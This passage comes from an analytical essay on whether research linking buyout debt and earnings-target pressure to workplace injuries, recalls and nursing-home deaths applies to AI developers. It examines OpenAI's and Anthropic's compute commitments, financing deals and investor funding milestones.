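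The older data can't fill this gap because disasters are too rare. Suppose each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, and a buyout doubles it. Cohn and colleagues' main sample had 114 companies, with 456 company-years before the buyouts and 456 after. The expected number of disasters would be about 0.5 before and 0.9 after. Nobody could detect the doubling from so few events, even though it would matter more than a change in the number of sprained backs. A lower injury rate also doesn't imply a lower chance of disaster unless the same precautions prevent both.

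One response is to use a substitute measure that is easier to observe, such as the time a developer spends testing a model before release. Medical researchers do this when they judge a drug by its effect on cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a result can sometimes carry over through such an intermediate measure, but their formula requires the measure to have the same relation to the final outcome in both groups. Applying it to AI developers would require knowing how much harm a lost week of testing causes. No one has measured this, and it can't be worked out from injury logs.

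### Comparing mechanisms step by step

Philosophers of science have suggested comparing how the cause works in the two groups, instead of comparing the groups' make-up. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) develops this idea, calling it comparative process tracing. Its main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which causes liver cancer in several animal species but much more readily in some than in others. People exposed to aflatoxin also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the disease too.

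In Khosrowi's account of the case, researchers first worked out the steps by which animals' bodies process the poison. They then considered where humans were most likely to differ, and compared the species at a late step through which any effect on cancer had to pass. If exposure changes that step in humans, the earlier steps must be working well enough to transmit the change, so researchers don't have to check each one.

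This method gives the direction of an effect but not its size. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) sets out Steel's argument that a cause has the same direction of effect in a new group if the mechanism is intact in at least some of its members and the cause does not work through conflicting paths in the group that researchers studied. The second condition matters for buyouts.

Buyouts probably fail this condition, because Cohn and colleagues' evidence suggests that monitoring reduces injuries and debt increases them. An investor who monitored a company closely without adding debt might make it safer than a buyout would, and one who added debt without monitoring might make it more dangerous. Debt, monitoring and relief from quarterly targets therefore each need their own comparison with AI developers, rather than a single comparison for buyouts as a whole.

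Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, also thinks mechanisms are central, but sees each transfer as a hypothesis to test. One of his examples is the American government's sale of broadcasting licences. Economists tested several auction designs in the laboratory in 1993 and 1994, and the one the government chose worked as they expected in the real sale. Steel objected that Guala doesn't specify where to compare the laboratory with the world. Guala replied in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing* (2010) that Steel's method is a more detailed form of reasoning by analogy, and that some transfers may work without it.

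Steel's objection concerns a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a study shows that deadline pressure leads a company to cut safety checks, and that fewer checks lead to accidents. Before applying it to OpenAI, a careful reader would want to know whether both steps hold there. But anyone who knows that already knows that deadlines cause accidents at OpenAI, and no longer needs the study. Steel's solution is to check only some of the steps, as the aflatoxin researchers did, and rely on the older study for the rest.

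Khosrowi doubts that this works when the cause has not yet acted in the new group. Aflatoxin researchers could study people who had already been exposed. But suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one country, and officials want to predict their effect in another where nobody has them yet. People there might use the nets for fishing. Officials couldn't learn this from the second country's existing data, and handing out nets to find out would make the first study unnecessary.

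AI developers have already faced deadlines and funding rounds, so people can examine what they did. But Anthropic has only recently become a listed company, and nobody has yet seen how its managers behave when they are about to narrowly miss a quarterly forecast.

For predictions of this second kind, Khosrowi suggests asking the people who will make the decisions, who can sometimes say what they would do. Altman's remark about Wall Street and safety is evidence of that sort. Khosrowi also warns that people can be overconfident about their own conduct or have reasons to misreport it. He recommends using several sources and asking people about others' behaviour as well as their own. Asking current and former employees would be a useful check on Altman's remark.

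### Supporting conditions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) that a result from one place is evidence about another only if it meets two further conditions. The cause must be able to play the same role in both places. And because a cause rarely works alone, everything else it needs in order to work must be present for at least some members of the new group.

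Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give an example in *Evidence alone is not enough* (LSE Impact Blog, 2012). Smaller school classes worked in Tennessee, but when California copied the policy, it lacked enough good teachers and classrooms. The Tennessee result was sound, and smaller classes could have helped in California too. But the study measured the effect of smaller classes when teachers and rooms were available, and the headline result left out this condition.

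Hardie and Cartwright recommend working out what produced the original result and then checking whether the same causes are present elsewhere. The nursing-home deaths seem to have depended not only on private equity ownership but also on the fixed daily rate and on patients who couldn't easily compare homes. The same owner might not cut staff in a business whose customers notice poor quality and leave.

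Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that asking how far a study generalises encourages poor reasoning, and that researchers should begin with the claim they want to establish about the new case. On this view, researchers would first ask what evidence would show that financial pressure makes a particular AI developer less safe. The buyout and stock market studies would be one source of evidence, along with the developer's financial accounts, its contracts and what its staff say.

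### Three questions for each mechanism

A finding about a mechanism such as debt or deadline pressure applies to an AI developer if the cause is present there, it changes what the developer's managers do, and that conduct leads to the same harm. The earnings-target study shows what each condition involves.

| Question | Answer at the listed companies in the study | Meaning of a "no" at an AI developer |
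|---|---|---|
| Is the cause present? | Yes: analysts forecast a profit that the company can narrowly miss | The study gives no reason to expect this pressure |
| Does it change conduct? | Probably: workloads rose and discretionary spending fell | Managers face the pressure but respond in some other way, such as cutting marketing |
| Does the conduct lead to the same harm? | Probably: more workers were injured | The study may help to predict conduct, but not the harm that follows |

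A "no" doesn't mean the developer is safe. A company with no debt avoids any harm that debt causes, but it may still be careless for other reasons. Three "yes" answers would support only the direction of the effect, not its size, which depends on how strongly each step works at the developer.

The older studies are likely to help most with how managers respond to financial pressure. A developer's accounts and contracts can show whether it owes money or faces a deadline, so research on warehouses isn't needed for that. Injury logs and Medicare records can't show whether cutting a week of model testing leads to harm, because that depends on the AI systems. The findings about managers are easier to carry over, and for an AI developer they may be more useful than the counts of injuries and deaths that made the studies well known.

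## Do AI developers carry anything like buyout debt?

Debt is the part of a buyout most likely to make a company less safe, and OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed very little. But both have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which can put financial pressure on a company much as a loan does.

A company that misses the due date on a loan payment can lose its assets, but spending on safety has no due date. Suppose a factory spends $10 million a year on inspections that cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The inspections save $20 million a year on average, twice what they cost. But a manager who is $10 million short of a loan payment can cancel them, and in 19 years out of 20 no accident will reveal the mistake.

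Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Badly run companies might both borrow more and make worse products, so the researchers looked for cases where money ran short for outside reasons. They used two events that cut the cash flow of whole industries, and they compared companies by how much of their debt fell due as the financial crisis began. Those with more debt due then had more recalls. Most had presumably agreed their repayment dates before anyone knew credit would dry up, so the dates are unlikely to reflect how careful a company was.

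In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw, two of the economists who later studied buyouts, reported a similar result for workers. Injury rates rose with debt and after falls in cash flow, and they dropped when companies received extra cash. That drop suggests that some companies would have spent more on safety if they could have afforded it.

Yet injuries fell after funds bought listed companies, even though the buyouts added a great deal of debt, perhaps because closer monitoring outweighed it.

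### How buyout funds take cash out

A fund can make money from a company long before selling it. It can have the company take out a new loan and pay the proceeds to the fund as a dividend. If the machine-parts maker in the earlier example borrowed another $100 million at 8 percent to pay such a dividend, it would owe $8 million more in interest every year and would have no new assets. The company can also sell its buildings, rent them back from the buyer and give the fund the money from the sale. Many funds also charge the companies they own for management advice.

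Gupta and colleagues looked for these costs at nursing homes in the first draft of their study. After a buyout, interest payments rose by about 325 percent, lease payments by 75 percent and management fees by 7.7 percent, while cash on hand fell by about 38 percent, according to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *New Study Finds that Private Equity Ownership of Nursing Homes Substantially Increased* (2021). The homes' net income didn't change. They concluded that money had moved from patient care to other costs, and that a home with so little cash might struggle to buy protective equipment in an epidemic.

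These percentages are less reliable than the finding on deaths because they come from the larger sample that the researchers narrowed before publishing in 2024. A home that started with almost no debt would also show a huge percentage rise after a modest loan.

### What AI developers have borrowed

OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which relies on The Information's review of the company's accounts. OpenAI spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter because it rents nearly all its computing.

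Anthropic owed $6.2 billion at the end of June, all in convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than 20 times what it owed. Banks led by Morgan Stanley have since given it a $15 billion line of credit, and it can borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, also in convertible notes.

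SpaceX borrows more conventionally. It sold $25 billion of bonds in June, just after its listing, and in October it announced a $40 billion chip-leasing deal with the investment firm Apollo, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026). Alphabet and Meta also borrow heavily, but they have advertising income to repay their debt.

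Other companies do most of the borrowing for OpenAI and Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI describes one such deal in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors led by Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. It buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loan. If Anthropic defaults, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it must then cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no guarantee and are repaid last. They receive 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed portion.

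Anthropic owes these lenders nothing directly. But its rent pays them back, and it can't walk away from the lease.

In October, Broadcom announced another deal of this kind, worth $63 billion. Five data-centre projects have borrowed a further $15.2 billion to build sites for Anthropic. They will repay it from the rent paid by Fluidstack, which will supply the sites to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Altogether, lenders have provided or promised about $113 billion whose repayment depends largely on Anthropic's future payments, 18 times what Anthropic itself had borrowed by June.

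OpenAI's suppliers have borrowed too. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, has $125.3 billion in borrowings, more than three times its cash and marketable securities (Asianet Newsable, *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*, 2026). Only part of that depends on OpenAI, and Oracle announced in November that the OpenAI contract was fully funded (CNA, *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*). SB Energy, a developer controlled by OpenAI's shareholder SoftBank, has signed 17 leases with OpenAI for about eight gigawatts of computing and warned prospective investors that it was substantially dependent on OpenAI (Hindustan Times, *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank's Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*). Nvidia may guarantee a $250 billion loan for another OpenAI site (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan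 for new OpenAI data center campus*, 2026).

Lenders have become more cautious. CoreWeave, which rents computing to OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, spent about 25 percent of its second-quarter revenue on interest. Investors later put its chance of failing to meet its obligations above 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. In October, borrowers seeking $5 billion for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway had to offer high interest rates, according to *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026). If CoreWeave failed, OpenAI would not have to repay its lenders, but it could lose computing it was counting on.

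### Payments that fall due whatever the revenue

The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a later total of $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in contracts without fixed amounts. OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March.

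Very little of this appears as debt in the companies' accounts. A lease generally goes on the balance sheet only when the equipment becomes available. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, up from about $50 billion six months earlier.

A purchase commitment resembles debt only to the extent that the buyer can't cancel it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic's contracts. These are the largest with a named supplier:

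| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | No, unless there is a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | No, and it owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | No, and it owes the minimum even if it uses less |
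| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only from capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure a site in time |

Anthropic can also leave most of these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them. An earlier draft of the prospectus put planned spending at $518 billion or more, and Anthropic stated in it that about 80 percent of the total either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic on the Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference".

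These contracts mostly require Anthropic to pay only once the supplier delivers, for example by finishing a data centre, whereas a bought-out company owes interest from the first day. After delivery the difference is smaller, because customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use while many of its own costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

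### What flat or falling revenue would do

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Computing and infrastructure cost roughly 58 percent of revenue, and the commitments due through 2030 total about $447.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Excluding computing and the $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, Anthropic's costs were about $5.7 billion in the quarter, or $23 billion a year.

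The table below assumes that these other costs stay the same and that the committed payments buy all the computing Anthropic needs. It also spreads the payments due after the first year evenly until the end of 2030, though they will probably start lower and rise. The cash figures start from 30 September 2026 and leave out any new borrowing.

| | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls 30 percent and stays there |
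|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $68 billion | $48 billion |
| Committed payments in the first year | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Other costs | $23 billion | $23 billion |
| Shortfall in the first year | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Shortfall in each later year | $71 billion | $91 billion |
| How long September's cash would last | About 2.5 years | About 2 years |
| How long it would last with the $107 billion from the listing and private share sale | About 4 years | About 3 years |

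One bad year would not endanger Anthropic. Even after a 30 percent fall, it would end the year with about $87 billion of the cash it held in September, not counting the money from its new shares. A lasting slump would be far more serious, because the committed payments rise to about $116 billion a year. The money from the new shares would keep Anthropic going for about another year, or slightly less, since some of it went to existing shareholders who sold.

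Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter alone, so a 30 percent fall would be an abrupt reversal, but it is conceivable. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

If its revenue fell short, Anthropic could borrow, but one of its main sources of credit would become more expensive. It can issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

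Anthropic could also leave the SpaceX contract, which costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery. If the committed totals include the whole contract, leaving would roughly halve the later shortfalls in the flat-revenue case, but Anthropic would also lose the computing capacity.

Kini and colleagues linked recalls to both debt and the risk of financial distress, and lenders see some risk at Anthropic. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, rates it BB+, one notch below investment grade. Bond fund managers expect the three main agencies to rate it one or two notches below investment grade.

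OpenAI would need new money even if its plans succeeded. It expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, while annual revenue grows from $36 billion to $350 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). At that rate, the $122 billion it raised in March would run out by 2028. OpenAI therefore has to keep persuading investors to fund it, whereas a buyout company has to satisfy its lenders.

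### Would the squeeze fall on safety?

Owing more rent may leave a nursing home with less money for nurses, but an AI developer that owes more for computing also has more computing. At least two thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. If customers bought less, Anthropic would have spare capacity and could use some of it to test its models more thoroughly.

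Any savings would have to come mainly from other costs, including staff, but dismissing safety researchers would save little. If 300 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees worked on safety at $1 million a year each, dismissing them all would save $300 million a year, less than half a percent of the committed payments due in the first year.

The pressure would be stronger on decisions that affect revenue. At the third-quarter revenue rate, holding back a model that would have added 10 percent costs about $570 million a month. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic (2026).

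A slump would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to enforce its rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That would be $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic says demand exceeds its available computing, so when it cuts off a rule-breaker it can resell the capacity. In a slump it would lose the revenue and save almost nothing, because it would still owe its suppliers.

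Fixed payments could therefore plausibly lead an AI developer to act unsafely, but mainly by influencing its decisions about releases and customers, not by causing it to cut safety staff.

### Do payments to shareholders drain an AI developer?

Several of Anthropic's largest suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic has since promised to spend at least $110 billion with it. Contracts with Google, Microsoft and Broadcom bring the total to about $430 billion.

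It is reasonable to compare this with cash extraction, because the suppliers collect their money whether or not Anthropic ever makes a profit, while its other shareholders have to wait for one. Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, even if a cheaper supplier appears. Anthropic warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

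But a nursing home that sells its building and rents it back is paying for something it used to own, while Anthropic is paying for computing it lacks. A buyout fund also controls the company that pays its fees, whereas Amazon and Google receive nonvoting shares in Anthropic, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes. Cash on hand fell at the nursing homes, but Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

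Some benefits have gone from landlord to tenant. To win OpenAI as a tenant, SB Energy gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The warrants were worth about $5.5 billion at the end of June.

The best test would be whether Anthropic pays its shareholders more for computing than an independent supplier would charge, since the excess would be a form of extraction. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the prospectus gives the value of the contracts but not how much computing each type of chip provides.

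The comparison would be much stronger if demand for Claude fell. Anthropic would then be short of money but still have to pay Google and Amazon, two of its shareholders, for computing it no longer needed.

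## Do funding milestones act like quarterly earnings targets?

A funding milestone is a condition that must be met before an investor pays part of a promised investment, and that part is called a conditional tranche. In 2026, Amazon and Google agreed to pay OpenAI and Anthropic large sums only after certain events, such as a stock market listing. Milestones could distort managers' decisions much as earnings targets do, but the ones that AI developers have accepted so far have probably put little pressure on them, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic could raise money elsewhere.

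### Why a threshold changes what managers do

Suppose an investor will release a tranche if a company's revenue for the year reaches $50 billion. Getting the tranche is worth $5 billion to the company, after subtracting the value of the shares it hands over. The managers can add $500 million to the year's revenue by releasing a product early and skipping some of its tests. The tranche makes skipping the tests more attractive by this amount:

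V × (chance of reaching the target if they skip the tests − chance if they don't)

V is the $5 billion. The table assumes that errors in the revenue forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 billion.

| Revenue forecast with full testing | Chance of reaching $50 billion with full testing | Chance if managers skip the tests | What the tranche adds to the gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
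| $47 billion | 0.1% | 0.6% | $24 million |
| $49.75 billion | 40% | 60% | $990 million |
| $53 billion | 99.87% | 99.98% | $6 million |

Skipping the tests also brings in the $500 million whatever the forecast. Ignoring running costs, suppose the resulting accidents would cost the company $600 million on average. Skipping the tests would then lose the company $100 million on average at a forecast of $47 billion or $53 billion, but would be well worth it at $49.75 billion, although the product is equally dangerous in all three cases. The investor counts revenue and not tests, so dropping them doesn't hurt the company's standing with the investor. The same reasoning led Caskey and Ozel to look for extra injuries at firms that only just met analysts' forecasts.

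The effect depends on the reward jumping when the measured number reaches a particular point. Managers also have to know they are close to that point and have a quick way to move the number. It also has to be hard for the company to get the same money from someone else.

### Which private deals contain a jump

Investors in young companies rarely hand over all the money at once. Under staged finance, they usually pay for a year or two of work and decide whether to continue when the company next needs cash. A company slightly behind its plans can usually still find investors at a slightly lower price, so a small shortfall doesn't sharply reduce its ability to raise money. It does if the company is nearly out of cash and nobody will invest until it reaches some standard, such as a working product.

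Managers also worry about a down round, in which a company sells shares at a lower price than in the previous round. Many investors protect themselves with a clause that gives them extra shares if this happens. Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for 10 million shares at $100 each, and the company later sells shares at $80. Under the strictest kind of clause, a full ratchet, the investor ends up with the 12.5 million shares that $1 billion would buy at the new price. The investor pays nothing for the extra 2.5 million shares, which reduce the other shareholders' percentage stakes.

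A milder kind, the weighted average, lowers the investor's price according to the size of the new sale:

new price = old price × (A + B) / (A + C)

A is the number of existing shares (100 million), B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price (8 million), and C is the number the company actually sold (10 million). The investor's price falls to $98.18, and the investor gets about 185,000 extra shares.

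Under either clause, the penalty grows gradually as the new share price falls further below the old one. If the company had sold its new shares at $99, even the full ratchet would have required only about 101,000 shares. Managers therefore have good reason to avoid a steep fall in the valuation but little reason to take risks over a one-dollar shortfall.

Some investors can veto a stock market listing below an agreed price. A company bound by such a veto can list freely at a dollar above that price but needs permission at a dollar below it, so its managers have a strong reason to make sure the price reaches the agreed level. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, studied the terms that 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion had given their investors. About 24 percent had given recent investors such a veto, and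 15 percent had guaranteed them a return at the listing.

Another common term, a liquidation preference, returns investors' money before founders and staff receive anything from a sale of the company. If investors with that right put in $1 billion and the company sells for $1.1 billion, founders and staff share $100 million. If it sells for $900 million, they get nothing. Founders who expect a price below $1 billion may therefore gamble on a risky product, since they lose nothing if it fails.

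These terms matter most at companies whose value is falling or barely covers what investors put in. OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between March and November. Anthropic's private valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Preferred shares, which carry these terms, normally convert to ordinary shares when a company lists, so most of the terms at Anthropic should have ended when it listed.

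Some private companies also let employees sell shares from time to time, often at a price based on the latest funding round. Staff counting on the money might press managers to meet a target before the sale. There is little sign of this at Anthropic. According to the website Parameter, employees there sold fewer shares than expected in an early 2026 sale, apparently because they thought the price would rise.

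### What Amazon and Google agreed

The conditional tranches come closest to an earnings target, because the contract itself sets the point at which the reward jumps.

| | Amazon and OpenAI | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | $15 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Conditional money | $35 billion | $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Condition | An undisclosed milestone, or a listing | Undisclosed "performance milestones" | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity |
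| Price of the conditional money | The same as for the first payment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Position by the end of July 2026 | Amazon had paid all of it | Google had still to pay | Amazon had probably paid $5 billion |

When Amazon and OpenAI announced their deal in February, Amazon promised the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met." According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the regulator the same day, Amazon would have to pay if OpenAI listed in the United States or upon its "meeting specified milestones." The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon could also buy some or all of the shares earlier.

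Under the contract that Amazon (2026) attached to that report, OpenAI had two business days to tell Amazon that a "Mandatory Funding Event" had occurred, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event, saying it was immaterial and private. It also blacked out a list of "Specified Events" that could delay the payment. The price works out to about $687.69 a share, the same as in the first payment. If other investors in the round became entitled to extra shares through a price-protection clause, Amazon would get the same adjustment on shares it hadn't yet bought.

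Many people believe that the blacked-out milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that performs as well as humans across most tasks. The public part of the contract never uses the term, and the idea comes from press reports. The Information reported in February that the conditions could include AGI, and The Verge and others speculated similarly. Altman's remark to CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" doesn't settle the question, though GeekWire thought it ruled out an AGI milestone. He was talking about agreements that end at AGI, like a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and a payment triggered by AGI would be a different arrangement.

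The difference between revenue and capability targets affects safety because a company can respond to a revenue target in many ways, some harmless, while a capability target directly rewards it for building a more powerful system quickly.

Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid. According to the Chinese journalist 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI hadn't reached the milestone either. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with computing. Microsoft had earlier considered suing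 over the Amazon deal.

If that account is right, a legal dispute delayed the money, and changes to OpenAI's models played no part in its release. OpenAI was even missing its own targets at the time. According to news reports in the week of the final payment, ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, seven months later than the company had projected.

Google's deal with Anthropic is harder to interpret. In April, Google invested $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion and promised $30 billion more if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Neither company has published the targets, which could concern revenue, the use of Google's chips or the quality of Claude.

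The valuation for Google's $30 billion investment is also unclear. Google already owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, and a contract capped its stake at 15 percent, as Fortune reported in June. The $30 billion would buy nearly 8 percent at a valuation of $350 billion, and about 3 percent even at $965 billion. Google must therefore either hold the new investment in a form that doesn't count towards the cap, such as convertible notes, or have negotiated a higher cap.

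Amazon may invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic, and the money becomes available as Amazon itself delivers computing capacity, according to its quarterly report (Amazon, 2026). Anthropic can then draw on it whenever it likes, until 30 months after its listing, which will be May 2029. Capefearadvisors reads the report the same way in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Press reports gave a misleading idea of this condition. PYMNTS's *Google Doubles Down on Anthropic With New $40 Billion Investment* said the investment depended on "certain commercial milestones," which makes it sound as though Anthropic had to hit sales targets. The milestone in fact puts pressure on Amazon's data-centre builders, and Anthropic can't reach it sooner by releasing a model early.

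Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's next funding round, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. It seems to have used the option, which would leave about $15 billion. GIC, the Singaporean state fund that helped lead Anthropic's May round, listed $5 billion from Amazon among the money raised, and Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting shares in that quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

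### When is a tranche worth chasing?

How hard a company will try to get a tranche depends on V, the difference between that money and the next best offer. The tranche's size is a poor predictor of this effort.

Suppose an investor has promised $30 billion if a company reaches a milestone, at a fixed valuation of $350 billion before the new money. The investor will own 30/380 of the company, or 7.9 percent. If outsiders now value the company at $700 billion, it will be worth $730 billion after the investment, and the investor's stake will be worth $57.6 billion. The existing owners will have given up $27.6 billion more than they received. They would be better off missing the milestone and selling outsiders 4.1 percent of the company for the same $30 billion.

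| What outsiders think the company is worth before the new money | Value of the shares the investor gets for $30 billion | Gain or loss to the existing owners from the tranche |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | $57.6 billion | Loss of $27.6 billion |
| $350 billion | $30 billion | None |
| $175 billion | $16.2 billion | Gain of $13.8 billion |
| Too little for anyone else to invest | Unclear | Possibly the survival of the company |

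The top row resembles Anthropic in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon invested at a $350 billion valuation, although other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower valuation because Amazon and Google were also selling it scarce computing capacity. If Google's $30 billion is at the same valuation, Anthropic has no financial reason to hurry to get it. If the price moves with the market, Google would pay roughly what other investors would, and V is close to zero.

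Anthropic wasn't short of money either, even before its listing, but it was short of computing capacity. A milestone that released chips could therefore have put more pressure on it than one that released cash, but there is no public evidence that Google tied its supply of chips to milestones.

The OpenAI contract also let Amazon buy the shares at February's price whenever it liked. This made the milestone matter less if OpenAI's value rose, because Amazon could profit whether or not OpenAI reached it. By November those shares were worth about $51 billion at OpenAI's new valuation. If OpenAI's value had fallen instead, Amazon would not have wanted to pay the old price, and only the milestone or a listing could have forced it to. OpenAI would therefore have needed the milestone most when other investors were backing away.

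Amazon could have kept both its cash and its right to buy for longer, so price alone doesn't explain why it paid so soon. But Amazon is a strategic partner as well as a shareholder. OpenAI had agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, so Amazon should get some of the money back as orders.

The milestones are therefore most likely to matter in a slump. In the previous section's example of falling revenue, Anthropic would run out of cash in a few years while its bills kept rising. Google's $30 billion tranche, unattractive at the height of the boom, could then become the cheapest funding available, if Google still had to pay it.

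### How a milestone differs from an earnings target

In October Amazon missed its earnings target by eight cents a share, and its shares fell more than 5 percent in late trading, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. A cautious sales forecast probably caused some of the fall. Investors saw the miss at once, and managers couldn't repair it because the quarter was over.

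OpenAI had about 34 months to reach its milestone. If it wasn't ready in June, it could try again in July and would only get the money a month later. Rushing would make sense if the deadline were near, cash were running out, or managers thought Amazon was about to find a way out of the deal. Earnings targets, by contrast, come every three months, and a company that strains to meet one often starts the next quarter in a worse position because it booked sales early or postponed repairs.

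Analysts set earnings forecasts without the company's consent, although managers try to influence them, and no analyst can excuse a miss on behalf of the whole market. A funding milestone is a private agreement that the two companies can change, and the investor can choose to pay even if the milestone is missed, as Amazon seems to have done. An investor that wants the company to succeed, and sells it computing, has little reason to withhold money over a narrow miss.

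Investors checking an AI developer's revenue can also have better information than stock analysts, who mostly have to rely on what a company publishes. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, which billed the customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two companies could probably tell if Anthropic brought sales forward to reach a revenue target. Better information makes crude manipulation harder, but it wouldn't necessarily help an investor notice that a developer had tested its model less, because billing records don't cover testing.

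The likely shortcuts differ as well. Cutting training or maintenance can help a firm meet an earnings target. Lower costs do not count toward a milestone based on revenue or a model's abilities, so an AI developer would get no closer to one by dismissing safety staff. It could get closer by releasing a model sooner or keeping customers who break the rules. Caskey and Ozel's finding about discretionary spending therefore has little relevance to such milestones. Their finding about heavier workloads may be more relevant, since a developer might drive its staff harder to finish a model in time.

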